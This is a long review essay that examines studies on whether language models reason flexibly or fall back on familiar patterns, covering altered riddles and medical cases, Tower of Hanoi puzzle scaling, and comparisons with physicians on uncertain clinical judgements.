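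Much of the early work made small changes to familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, put new names and numbers into school arithmetic problems, and models' accuracy fell even when only the numbers changed. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) added one irrelevant sentence to each problem, such as a sentence about Judy's mother in a question about how many apples Judy has. On a standard set of school problems, GPT-4 used the irrelevant sentence in its working 21.1 percent of the time when the sentence was chosen at random, and 35.5 percent when it shared a name with the question. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 18.4 and 57.9 percent. Using the sentence didn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, and GPT-4 almost never used it on simpler, artificial problems.

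The two models were also more easily misled at the start of a solution, when many steps remained, than near the end. Aoki and colleagues think the models could look only a few steps ahead and matched names instead when the goal was farther away.

The two kinds of change work well together. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles altered so that they become easy, and moves 64 of them to a new setting with the same logic and answer. If a model fails the unpuzzle but solves the version in the new setting, it had the ability to solve the problem and the familiar wording interfered. However, the researchers had models such as o1 write the new versions and kept only those that the same model could then solve, so the results probably overstate those models' performance.

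### People get stuck too

Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for persisting with a familiar solution when a detail of the problem calls for another. Abraham Luchins described it in 1942, in experiments where people measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems that worked this way, they received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used the long method again, although they could have filled the first jar and poured off 3 units.

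Human experts can also miss a better solution when a familiar one is available. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a familiar checkmate and a quicker, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar checkmate and missed the quicker one, even though they said they were still looking for something better. The strongest players were the least affected.

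A model that gets stuck may therefore still resemble an expert. It matters how often it gets stuck compared with experts on the same problems, but few studies have measured that.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles so that they no longer needed a trick answer. They gave both versions to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One riddle is how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The usual answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

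The nine models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly, but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. All of them did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 percent correctly compared with 50.5 percent of the real ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8 percent of the time.

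The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every real riddle and asked the model to continue it word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is the study's best evidence for an Einstellung effect, because general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

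The comparison with people is less convincing. Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining people had no remembered answer to resist. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle many times might also reply that Friday is a horse when given the changed version. The models also answered with their thinking modes off, which may have made their answers less accurate.

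But extra thinking doesn't reliably remove the problem. *BrainBench* (2026) tests models on several kinds of trick question. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest, at 47 percent, and the much older GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73 percent. In most other categories, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o came last.

### Changing one line of a medical history

A 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He smokes, and both he and his relatives have had collapsed lungs. The expected diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, the only difference is that he has previously had a blood clot in a deep vein instead of a collapsed lung. The expected diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lungs. One of the models tested diagnosed a collapsed lung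 both times.

This is one of 5,383 pairs of cases, covering 49 diseases, that Chen, Zhu and colleagues used in *MedEinst* (2026) to look for the Einstellung effect in medical diagnosis. They started from a public collection of synthetic patients that lists each patient's possible diagnoses with their probabilities, and kept patients whose correct diagnosis and its closest rival were less than 0.5 percent apart in probability. A language model turned each record into a patient's story, picked out the finding that best supported the original diagnosis, and replaced it with one typical of the rival disease, leaving the rest of the story unchanged. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the result, and a pair stayed in the set if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

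The main measure is the trap rate, the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which the model gives the old diagnosis again after the change. If f(c) is the model's diagnosis of the original case, f(t) its diagnosis of the altered case and y the original diagnosis, then

trap rate = number of pairs with f(c) = y and f(t) = y / number of pairs with f(c) = y

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30 percent of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 51.87 percent of the time (the trap rate), switched to the correct new one about 29 percent of the time and named some other disease about 19 percent of the time. It got both cases right in 15.78 percent of all pairs.

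The same calculation for other models shows why the trap rate can mislead.

| Model | Originals correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Named another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

The last three columns are percentages of the original problems that each model got right, not of all problems. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has a lower trap rate than GPT-5, mainly because it makes other mistakes instead, and it switches correctly less often. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' argument that stronger models are more prone to the Einstellung effect because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The researchers themselves found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

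### How the models went wrong

To find out why models kept the old diagnosis, Chen and colleagues classified the reasoning behind the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In about 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the key finding. In 43 percent it mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight, and in 22 percent it explained it away to keep the old diagnosis. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases where the model noticed the finding, but all three add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all the errors.

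GPT-5 classified the reasoning, and human experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with it. The categories describe what the models wrote, which may differ from what produced the diagnosis. For GPT-5's own reasoning, the researchers presumably relied on what appeared in its answers, since OpenAI withholds the raw traces.

The researchers then built a system that makes a model list the patient's findings, look up which ones separate the candidate diseases, and check which findings to expect from each disease. The system raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the originals from 40 to 69 percent and lowered its trap rate from 43 to 34 percent. But when the model got the original right, its rate of correct switches rose only from 29 to 35 percent. Listing every finding should have helped more if the model's main problem had been overlooking the new one. The system also learned from 853 training cases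 from a larger set built in the same way, so part of the gain may come from practice on this kind of case.

### Does the new finding settle the diagnosis?

The original cases were nearly tied between two diseases, so choosing the expected one was partly luck. A model that picked between the two at random would get half the originals right and have a trap rate of 50 percent, almost the same as GPT-5's figures. But when GPT-5 had got the original right and chose one of the two diseases on the altered case, it kept the old one 64 percent of the time, more often than a random choice would. The change should have made the new disease more likely, because one good piece of evidence should be enough to decide a nearly tied case.

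It is less clear whether the altered stories gave enough evidence for the new diagnosis. The three judge models were told to check whether the altered story made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", not whether it made it more likely than the old one. In the example, a past clot is a strong reason to suspect an embolism, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and the patient is still a young smoker whose relatives have had collapsed lungs. A doctor would want a scan before choosing between the two. Some answers counted as falling into the trap may therefore be defensible.

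The three models that judged the pairs also took the test. This probably didn't inflate their trap rates, since at least two of them had to approve each pair. But it weakens the check on the labels, because a model that sees a proposed diagnosis may accept it too readily. GPT-5 may even have approved a new diagnosis as a judge and then failed to give it when tested.

A review by four physicians provides a better check. They assessed 1,500 of the pairs on seven points, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edits minimal, and 96.1 percent of the pairs passed on all seven. So probably few of the diagnoses were unreasonable. But the paper gives no score for physicians diagnosing the cases themselves, so we can't tell from it whether a good doctor would keep the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, which kept it about half the time.

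### Physicians on the same test

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, tested both physicians and language models on 100 multiple-choice questions they wrote so that familiar cues suggest the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually makes doctors worry about bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. GPT-4o still considered such a bleed possible. In another, the blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

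Five physicians averaged 66 percent, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent and o1 scored 48 percent. All the models date from around the end of 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

Most of the physicians missed each of 20 questions, and their average was 36 percent on those and 73 percent on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51 percent on the 20 and so must have scored about 52 percent on the rest. The physicians were bound to score lower on questions selected because they missed them, but it is still striking that DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well on both sets. It was reliably right on nine of the 20, apparently because it kept to the conditions in the question. The model and the physicians were both inflexible at times, but on different questions.

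Unlike the MedEinst cases, these questions have no unaltered versions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model would have been right about an ordinary patient. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet confirmed that the questions measure the Einstellung effect rather than, for example, a lack of common sense.

### Taking away the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. They used the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

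All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54, while Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine in the questions had not changed, so a model that had worked out the answers by reasoning should have kept its score.

But removing the correct option made the task different, because the test-taker could no longer just see that an option fit and had to reject every remaining one with nothing better to compare them with. In one question the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". With that option gone, a mild treatment may look like the best choice, even to someone who would have preferred to reassure the patient. No people took either version, so we don't know how many points physicians would have lost. The results still suggest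 that some of the models' success came from recognising a good option in the list, and that the two reasoning models depended on this less.

### Making the puzzle longer

Difficulty is another thing that researchers can change. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

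M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The same rule works for any number of disks, so someone who knows it has nothing new to work out when disks are added, though they have many more chances to make a mistake.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models that included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A program checked every move. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Around that point they began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

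Some of the failures were odd. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. It did far worse at River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, but the model made about four before its first mistake. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web.

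Sceptics took the results as strong support for their position. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented them as evidence that even the latest reasoning models cannot reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

### Was the puzzle test fair?

The best-known reply is Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), for which he credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. He also objected that a model might stop listing moves because the list was long. One had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves, they nearly always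 succeeded, though he ran too few trials to be sure of the rate.

The first objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the larger River Crossing puzzles from a later version of their paper. They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The second objection explains less. Lawsen estimated that the models had room for the full list of moves up to 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. In the later version, Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. If a model had simply stopped early, its list would have been short but correct.

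In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so that it never had to write a long list. It still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four, which takes many moves but is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the same two trips can be repeated until everyone is over. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for its puzzles with two and three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

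The Apple researchers reply that solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are well known and probably in the training data. They compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. A correct program still shows that the model can produce the general rule, from memory or otherwise. Together with the finding that supplying the procedure didn't help, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the rule rather than finding it.

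### What a sudden collapse can show

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose a way to tell reasoning from heuristics. If a model really follows a procedure, they say, its accuracy should fall gradually as a puzzle grows, while a model that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this. If p is the chance that any one move is correct, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is roughly

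P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

Suppose a model applies the right rule to the Tower of Hanoi but makes an average of one error per 1,000 moves. It will solve the puzzle 88 percent of the time with seven disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve. This drop looks like a collapse, although the model's method and error rate stay the same.

A constant error rate per move can't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures. Apple found its accuracy nearly perfect with five disks. If we take that to mean 95 percent, the same error rate per move would give a success rate of about 66 percent with eight disks, but the model solved almost none. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. It may have lost track of where the disks were, as a person would without a board. Or it may have known the short solutions well but the general rule only loosely. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

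If language models fail on long puzzles because they lose track, it should be possible to engineer around the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves without a mistake. Failure on long puzzles therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what people can build from such models, though the result doesn't show that any one model could do the same alone.

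### Do newer models still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and thought it would be interesting to repeat the tests.

Two 2026 studies partly do so, with models released before GPT-5.5. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and again found sharp drops, with accuracy often falling by more than 50 percent once a puzzle passed a certain level of difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a clear difference between generations on logical proofs of increasing length. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40 percent on the longest problems,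 while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 declined only gently. But progress was uneven, as Claude Opus 4.5 did badly even on very short problems.

The results on proofs make Bubeck's statement more plausible but don't confirm it. They are also consistent with the interpretation of Subbarao Kambhampati, who told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed a limit on how far training lets a model follow steps. He said newer models have raised that limit, mostly without learning the underlying procedure. A model that solves the puzzle with ten disks instead of eight could support either view.

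The error rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi would help to show whether a model has learned the procedure or relies on familiar solutions. A model that has learned the procedure and can keep track of the disks should be about as reliable on each move with twelve disks as with six. A model that relies on familiar solutions should become less reliable once the puzzle is larger than those it has seen. It should also do worse if the rules change slightly, for example if one disk may never rest on the middle peg, because the memorised list of moves would then be wrong.

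## Do models judge uncertain cases as experienced practitioners do?

No program can check whether a frail woman with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy, the way one can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Trials rarely include many patients like her, and good specialists disagree about what to do. Guidelines cover the more common cases, and a model that has learned them may handle those cases well. When guidelines don't cover a case, doctors rely on what they have learned from treating patients, such as how seriously to take a slightly abnormal blood test in someone who otherwise seems well. If language models lack this knowledge, their judgments should differ most from those of experienced doctors in such cases.

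Uncertain cases are hard to mark because they have no answer key, so researchers usually compare the model's answers with those of a panel of experienced practitioners. A model may lose marks because it judged badly or because the practitioners disagreed, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### How a script concordance test works

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess reasoning under uncertainty. The tests measure how a new finding changes a doctor's view of a case. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information (Hudon, Phan and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*). The test-taker rates the effect of the information on a scale from −2 (the hypothesis becomes much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), where 0 means no change. A panel, ideally of 15 to 20 experts, answers the same items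 beforehand. The panel's most common answer earns full credit, and its less common answers earn partial credit.

One of their items concerns a patient with a cough who may have pneumonia severe enough to need hospital care. The new finding is a normal oxygen level of 97 percent. Suppose that nine of 15 doctors on a panel choose −1, four choose −2 and two choose 0. Under the usual scoring rule,

credit for an answer = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most popular answer

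An answer of −1 therefore earns 9/9 = 1, −2 earns 4/9 = 0.44, 0 earns 2/9 = 0.22, and the two positive answers earn nothing.

A randomly chosen member of this panel would score only about 0.75 on the item, so an expert can score 75 percent. The score also depends on the strength of the answer. A test-taker who correctly sees that the oxygen level counts against severe pneumonia but answers −2 loses more than half the credit.

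Scores also depend on who is on the panel. Hudon and colleagues used language models as their panel, and 25 medical students averaged 0.15 on the oxygen item. This shows only that the students disagreed with the models, not that they judged the finding badly.

### Models on 750 test items

McCoy and colleagues published the largest comparison of models and doctors on these tests in NEJM AI in 2025. Their benchmark has 750 questions from ten collections. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 63.9 percent, o1-preview 58.2, DeepSeek-R1 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1. Models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell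 short of senior residents and attending physicians.

Senior doctors answered the same kind of question under the same scoring rule, so their scores are a better comparison than the models' usual results on multiple-choice medical exams. The models scored much lower here than they usually do on those exams, but that difference means little because disagreement within the panel lowers everyone's score.

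Models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which the researchers call overconfidence. Some of this may reflect how the models used the scale, since a model could judge a finding correctly and still use "+2" for what doctors call "+1". Researchers could check this by changing every +2 to +1 and every −2 to −1, then scoring the answers again. The shortage of zeros is harder to explain this way, because a model that treats an irrelevant finding as relevant has misjudged its medical significance.

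Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that training models to reason step by step may encourage them to commit too early. An earlier version of the benchmark study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gives some support, since o1-preview scored about five points lower than the non-reasoning GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the later version.

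*ER-Reason* (2025) takes its cases from a more demanding source, real hospital notes. Emergency physicians used these notes to write 787 items of this kind, following each patient from arrival through examination to admission. The researchers also measured how well two physicians agreed with each other. They want a model to agree with physicians at least that well, which is a fairer target than a perfect score.

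### Other comparisons with doctors

A 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues got better results with o1-preview, one of the weaker models on the script concordance benchmark. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model matched or exceeded physicians at reasoning under uncertainty and at triage, the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care. The model worked only from text, so the study didn't test what doctors learn from seeing and examining a patient.

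The study's most quoted result is a score of 89 percent for the model and 34 percent for physicians on planning a patient's care. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the scoring scheme gave points for up to 22 items and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that lists everything it can think of will collect most of the points and outscore a doctor who orders only the tests the patient needs. The objection is strong for this result because planning care well includes choosing what to leave out. It doesn't apply to the triage result in the same way.

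Rao and colleagues took 21 models through 29 standard cases in stages. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possible diagnoses early on, when they tended to settle on one disease too soon. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would miss this weakness, because a model can get that diagnosis right even if it ignored the alternatives at the start. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports overall scores from 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78 percent for Grok 4 and GPT-5, with newer models generally ahead of older ones.

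### Agreeing with a divided panel

Every two years, breast cancer specialists meet at the St. Gallen conference and vote on treatment questions that the evidence doesn't settle. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* (Pan, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 139 of the questions from the 2025 conference. The researchers gave the models two sets of treatment guidelines, asked each question at least five times, and checked whether each model's most frequent answer matched the panel's.

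DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each agreed with the panel on 84 percent of the questions that Pan and colleagues call evidence-based, but on only 59 percent of those they call experience-based. GPT-4o agreed with the panel on 88 and 54 percent, respectively. Pan and colleagues conclude that the models summarise guidelines well but don't capture the nuances of clinical judgement.

The way they divided the questions undermines this conclusion. The 25 evidence-based questions were those on which at least 80 percent of the experts chose the same option. The 114 experience-based questions were the rest, so the experts agreed less on them.

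Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate how much this matters by treating an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a proportion p of experts choose the majority answer, another expert with similar training should also choose it with probability p, so

expected accuracy = p

If p is 0.6 on each of 100 questions, another expert should match the majority about 60 times and has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it 80 times or more. Five radiologists set the reference answers for a collection of chest X-rays, and three others took the test. Much as the formula predicts, the three were about 95 percent accurate when the five agreed and 63 percent accurate when the five split three to two.

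The same reasoning gives a fairer standard for the breast cancer study. The panel's most popular option received an average of 62 percent of the votes across all 139 questions. Its average share must have been between 80 and 100 percent on the 25 evidence-based questions, and therefore between 54 and 58 percent on the 114 experience-based ones. A typical panel member would thus have agreed with the most popular answer on 54 to 58 percent of the experience-based questions, and the three models agreed with it on 54 to 59 percent. DeepSeek-V3's drop from 84 to 59 percent is about what we would expect if it were another member of the panel.

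Disagreement among experts can also hide a model's lack of skill, so these results don't show that the models judge as well as the panel. Elangovan and colleagues found an example when they tested how well models spotted medical devices on the X-rays, using F1, a score that combines missed findings and false alarms. Radiologists scored more than 20 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 when the five reference doctors agreed, but slightly lower than the models when the five were split. The models performed about equally well on both sets, so they would have looked like experts if only the split cases had been tested.

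A model could also predict which option most experts will prefer, and so match the majority more often than a panel member does. A panel member votes for the treatment she thinks best, and her vote may be a reasonable minority view.

### Which disagreements are mistakes?

Judging whether a disagreement is reasonable requires reading the reasons for it. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) did this in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, using 81 questions from the same conference. They tested four newer models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which could search the web in most cases. The models chose the panel's favourite option 58.6 percent of the time, against 29.8 percent expected from guessing. On questions with only two options, they chose it 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected from guessing, but the sample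 was too small to rule out chance.

Agreement between models and experts depended mainly on how strongly the experts agreed among themselves. For a question with k options, the researchers measured this as

consensus strength = 100 × (share of votes for the top option − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For example, if the favourite of four options gets 70 percent of the votes, the strength is 60. Each additional point multiplied the odds that a model would agree by about 1.04, so 20 more points roughly doubled them.

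On 40 of the 81 questions, at most two of the four models agreed with the panel. Oseledchyk, an oncologist, read the models' reasons and judged that they had missed or misread evidence on 18 of these questions, made a defensible choice on 14, and raised a point on eight that the panel might have underrated. Only Oseledchyk classified the questions, and another reader might well have divided them differently.

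Most of the 18 mistakes concerned drugs for one common type of breast cancer. In seven scenarios, none of the models mentioned an important trial called NATALEE, although one of them applied its results correctly in other scenarios. Doctors can learn the results of a published trial without years of practice, so these mistakes look more like a failure to use available knowledge than a lack of practical experience. They also resemble the mistakes in the altered medical cases, where models sometimes mentioned the decisive finding but gave it too little weight.

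### From guidelines to patients

Other studies compare models' knowledge of a field with their ability to apply it to a patient. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 125 questions from the Chinese licensing exam for prenatal ultrasound to three models and two doctors, a chief physician with more than 15 years of experience in the specialty and an attending physician with between five and eight.

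| Test-taker | All 125 questions | 20 case vignettes | 47 sequential questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | 89.6% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Attending physician | 80.0% | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 60.0% | 91.5% |
| Grok-4 | 84.8% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 89.4% |

The models recalled facts about as well as the doctors did. On the case vignettes, which describe a patient and ask for a judgement, they scored 25 to 35 points lower than the chief physician. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are useful sources of knowledge but not yet ready to reason about patients on their own.

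The vignettes are weak evidence for that, since there were only 20 and a 25-point gap is five questions. The attending physician did about as badly as the models, so the result may reflect one outstanding doctor more than doctors in general. Grok-4 also scored slightly higher than the chief physician on the sequential questions, which suggests the opposite. Those questions reveal a case in steps and require judgement as the information changes, which is close to what a script concordance test measures. All the questions had an official correct answer, so none was uncertain in the way that the St. Gallen questions are.

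*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,536 items at three levels. Its scoring scheme links each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. Ten models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3, answered 97.5 to 99.7 percent of the questions about guidelines correctly. They scored 29 to 66 percent of the points on short cases that stated the problem and gave all the necessary information, and 18 to 45 percent when they had to identify the problem themselves from a real laboratory report.

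On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 77 percent of the points for picking out the important information, but only 37 percent for applying the right rule to the patient, 17 percent for matching the case to the evidence and 16 percent for recommending what to do next.

A model earned the points for matching evidence only if it named a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although its task was only to interpret the report. A correct interpretation without a source therefore lost these points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a doctor check the advice. That is a good reason to want sources, but few experienced doctors would cite a guideline unprompted when explaining a blood test to a colleague.

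This doesn't explain the low score for recommendations. Answer length may account for some of it, because longer answers earned more points. Models may also have given sensible advice that differed from the scoring scheme. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear how many points a good clinician would earn. The models' near-perfect recall does rule out ignorance of the guidelines as an explanation for the drop.

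### Measuring expertise without an answer key

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess expert judgement that needs neither a correct answer nor a panel. They built on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, and the measure is called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. It rests on two things that any expert should be able to do. An expert should give different judgements of cases that differ, and the same judgement when the same case comes up again. The index is the ratio

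CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a judge's average ratings of different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each case. Inconsistency is the average variance among repeated ratings of the same case.

Suppose that two doctors rate the likelihood of pneumonia in three patients, from 0 to 100, and rate each patient again a month later.

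| Patient | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with pneumonia | 80, 84 | 70, 50 |
| Man with a broken hip and healthy lungs | 20, 16 | 30, 50 |
| Patient with an unclear X-ray | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |

Doctor A's average ratings are 82, 18 and 50. Their variance is 1,024, which we double because she rated each patient twice, giving a discrimination of 2,048. The variances of her repeated ratings are 8, 8 and 0, so her average inconsistency is 5.33 and her index is 2,048 / 5.33 = 384. Doctor B's averages are 60, 40 and 50, which give a discrimination of 200. His inconsistency is also 200, so his index is 1. His ratings differ between patients no more than we would expect from his inconsistency in rating the same patient.

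A third doctor bases her ratings on the type of X-ray machine. The man with the broken hip was X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so the doctor rates him 80 and 84. The woman with pneumonia walked to the X-ray department, so the doctor rates her 20 and 16. The third image doesn't show which machine took it, so the doctor rates it 50 both times. She has the same six numbers as Doctor A, and so the same index, 384, although she is wrong about both clear cases.

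A low index is thus good evidence against expertise, but someone who consistently applies a wrong rule can also get a high one. This is a serious limitation for language models, since the question is often whether they rely on a shortcut. Developers can also make a model always choose the most likely next word, so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. Inconsistency would then be close to zero and the index very large, even if the model's judgement had not improved.

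The breast cancer results show that a model's consistency may reveal little about whether it agrees with the panel. On average, DeepSeek-V3 gave its most frequent answer 87 percent of the time. The published figures imply that it was nearly as consistent on questions where it disagreed with the panel (about 81 percent) as on those where it agreed (about 90 percent).

The index also does not detect a constant bias. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, compared models with an international panel that had rated possible items for reports on a type of spinal surgery. The models ranked the items in a similar order to the experts but did not reliably separate the items the panel had endorsed from the ones it disputed, mainly because the models rated items too favourably. If a model added the same amount to every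 rating, its index would not change, but it would endorse items that the experts had not.

### Sensing a mistake

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that chatbots aren't experts because they can't recognize when they may be wrong. People notice how easily a thought comes to them, an ease psychologists call fluency. Experts expect familiar tasks to feel easy, so when one feels awkward, they suspect a problem and look again. Beginners find every task awkward, so the feeling doesn't alert them to mistakes. Cash and Oppenheimer see no evidence that chatbots have anything comparable to the experts' warning.

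Chatbots may judge some kinds of uncertainty well because they can learn from text that longer anagrams are harder, or that a football team with a better record is likelier to win. They should have more trouble when the only clue is how their own attempt at a task went. In a study by Cash and colleagues, chatbots' confidence in their predictions about football games and awards shows was at least as accurate as people's. Both groups also played a drawing game and estimated their own scores before and after. People's estimates were more accurate after playing, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's were less accurate.

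The people in that study were online volunteers rather than experts, and the chatbots have long since been replaced. Human feelings of fluency are also an unreliable guide, as Cash and Oppenheimer acknowledge and Kahneman and Klein would agree. Experts are, on average, better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated doctor is 80 percent sure of each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them should be correct. Calibration doesn't require feelings, so a chatbot could achieve it too.

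Evidence from medicine is mixed. Jiang and colleagues describe a working paper by Meincke and colleagues in which models diagnosed simulated patients step by step, and the models' stated confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. But Du and colleagues tested how well models preserved the uncertainty expressed in 1,200 clinical documents, and found that they kept the original level less than half the time. The models turned "possible" findings into definite ones and made definite findings vague. Failing to report someone else's doubt is different from failing to recognise one's own, but either would mislead a doctor who relied on the result.

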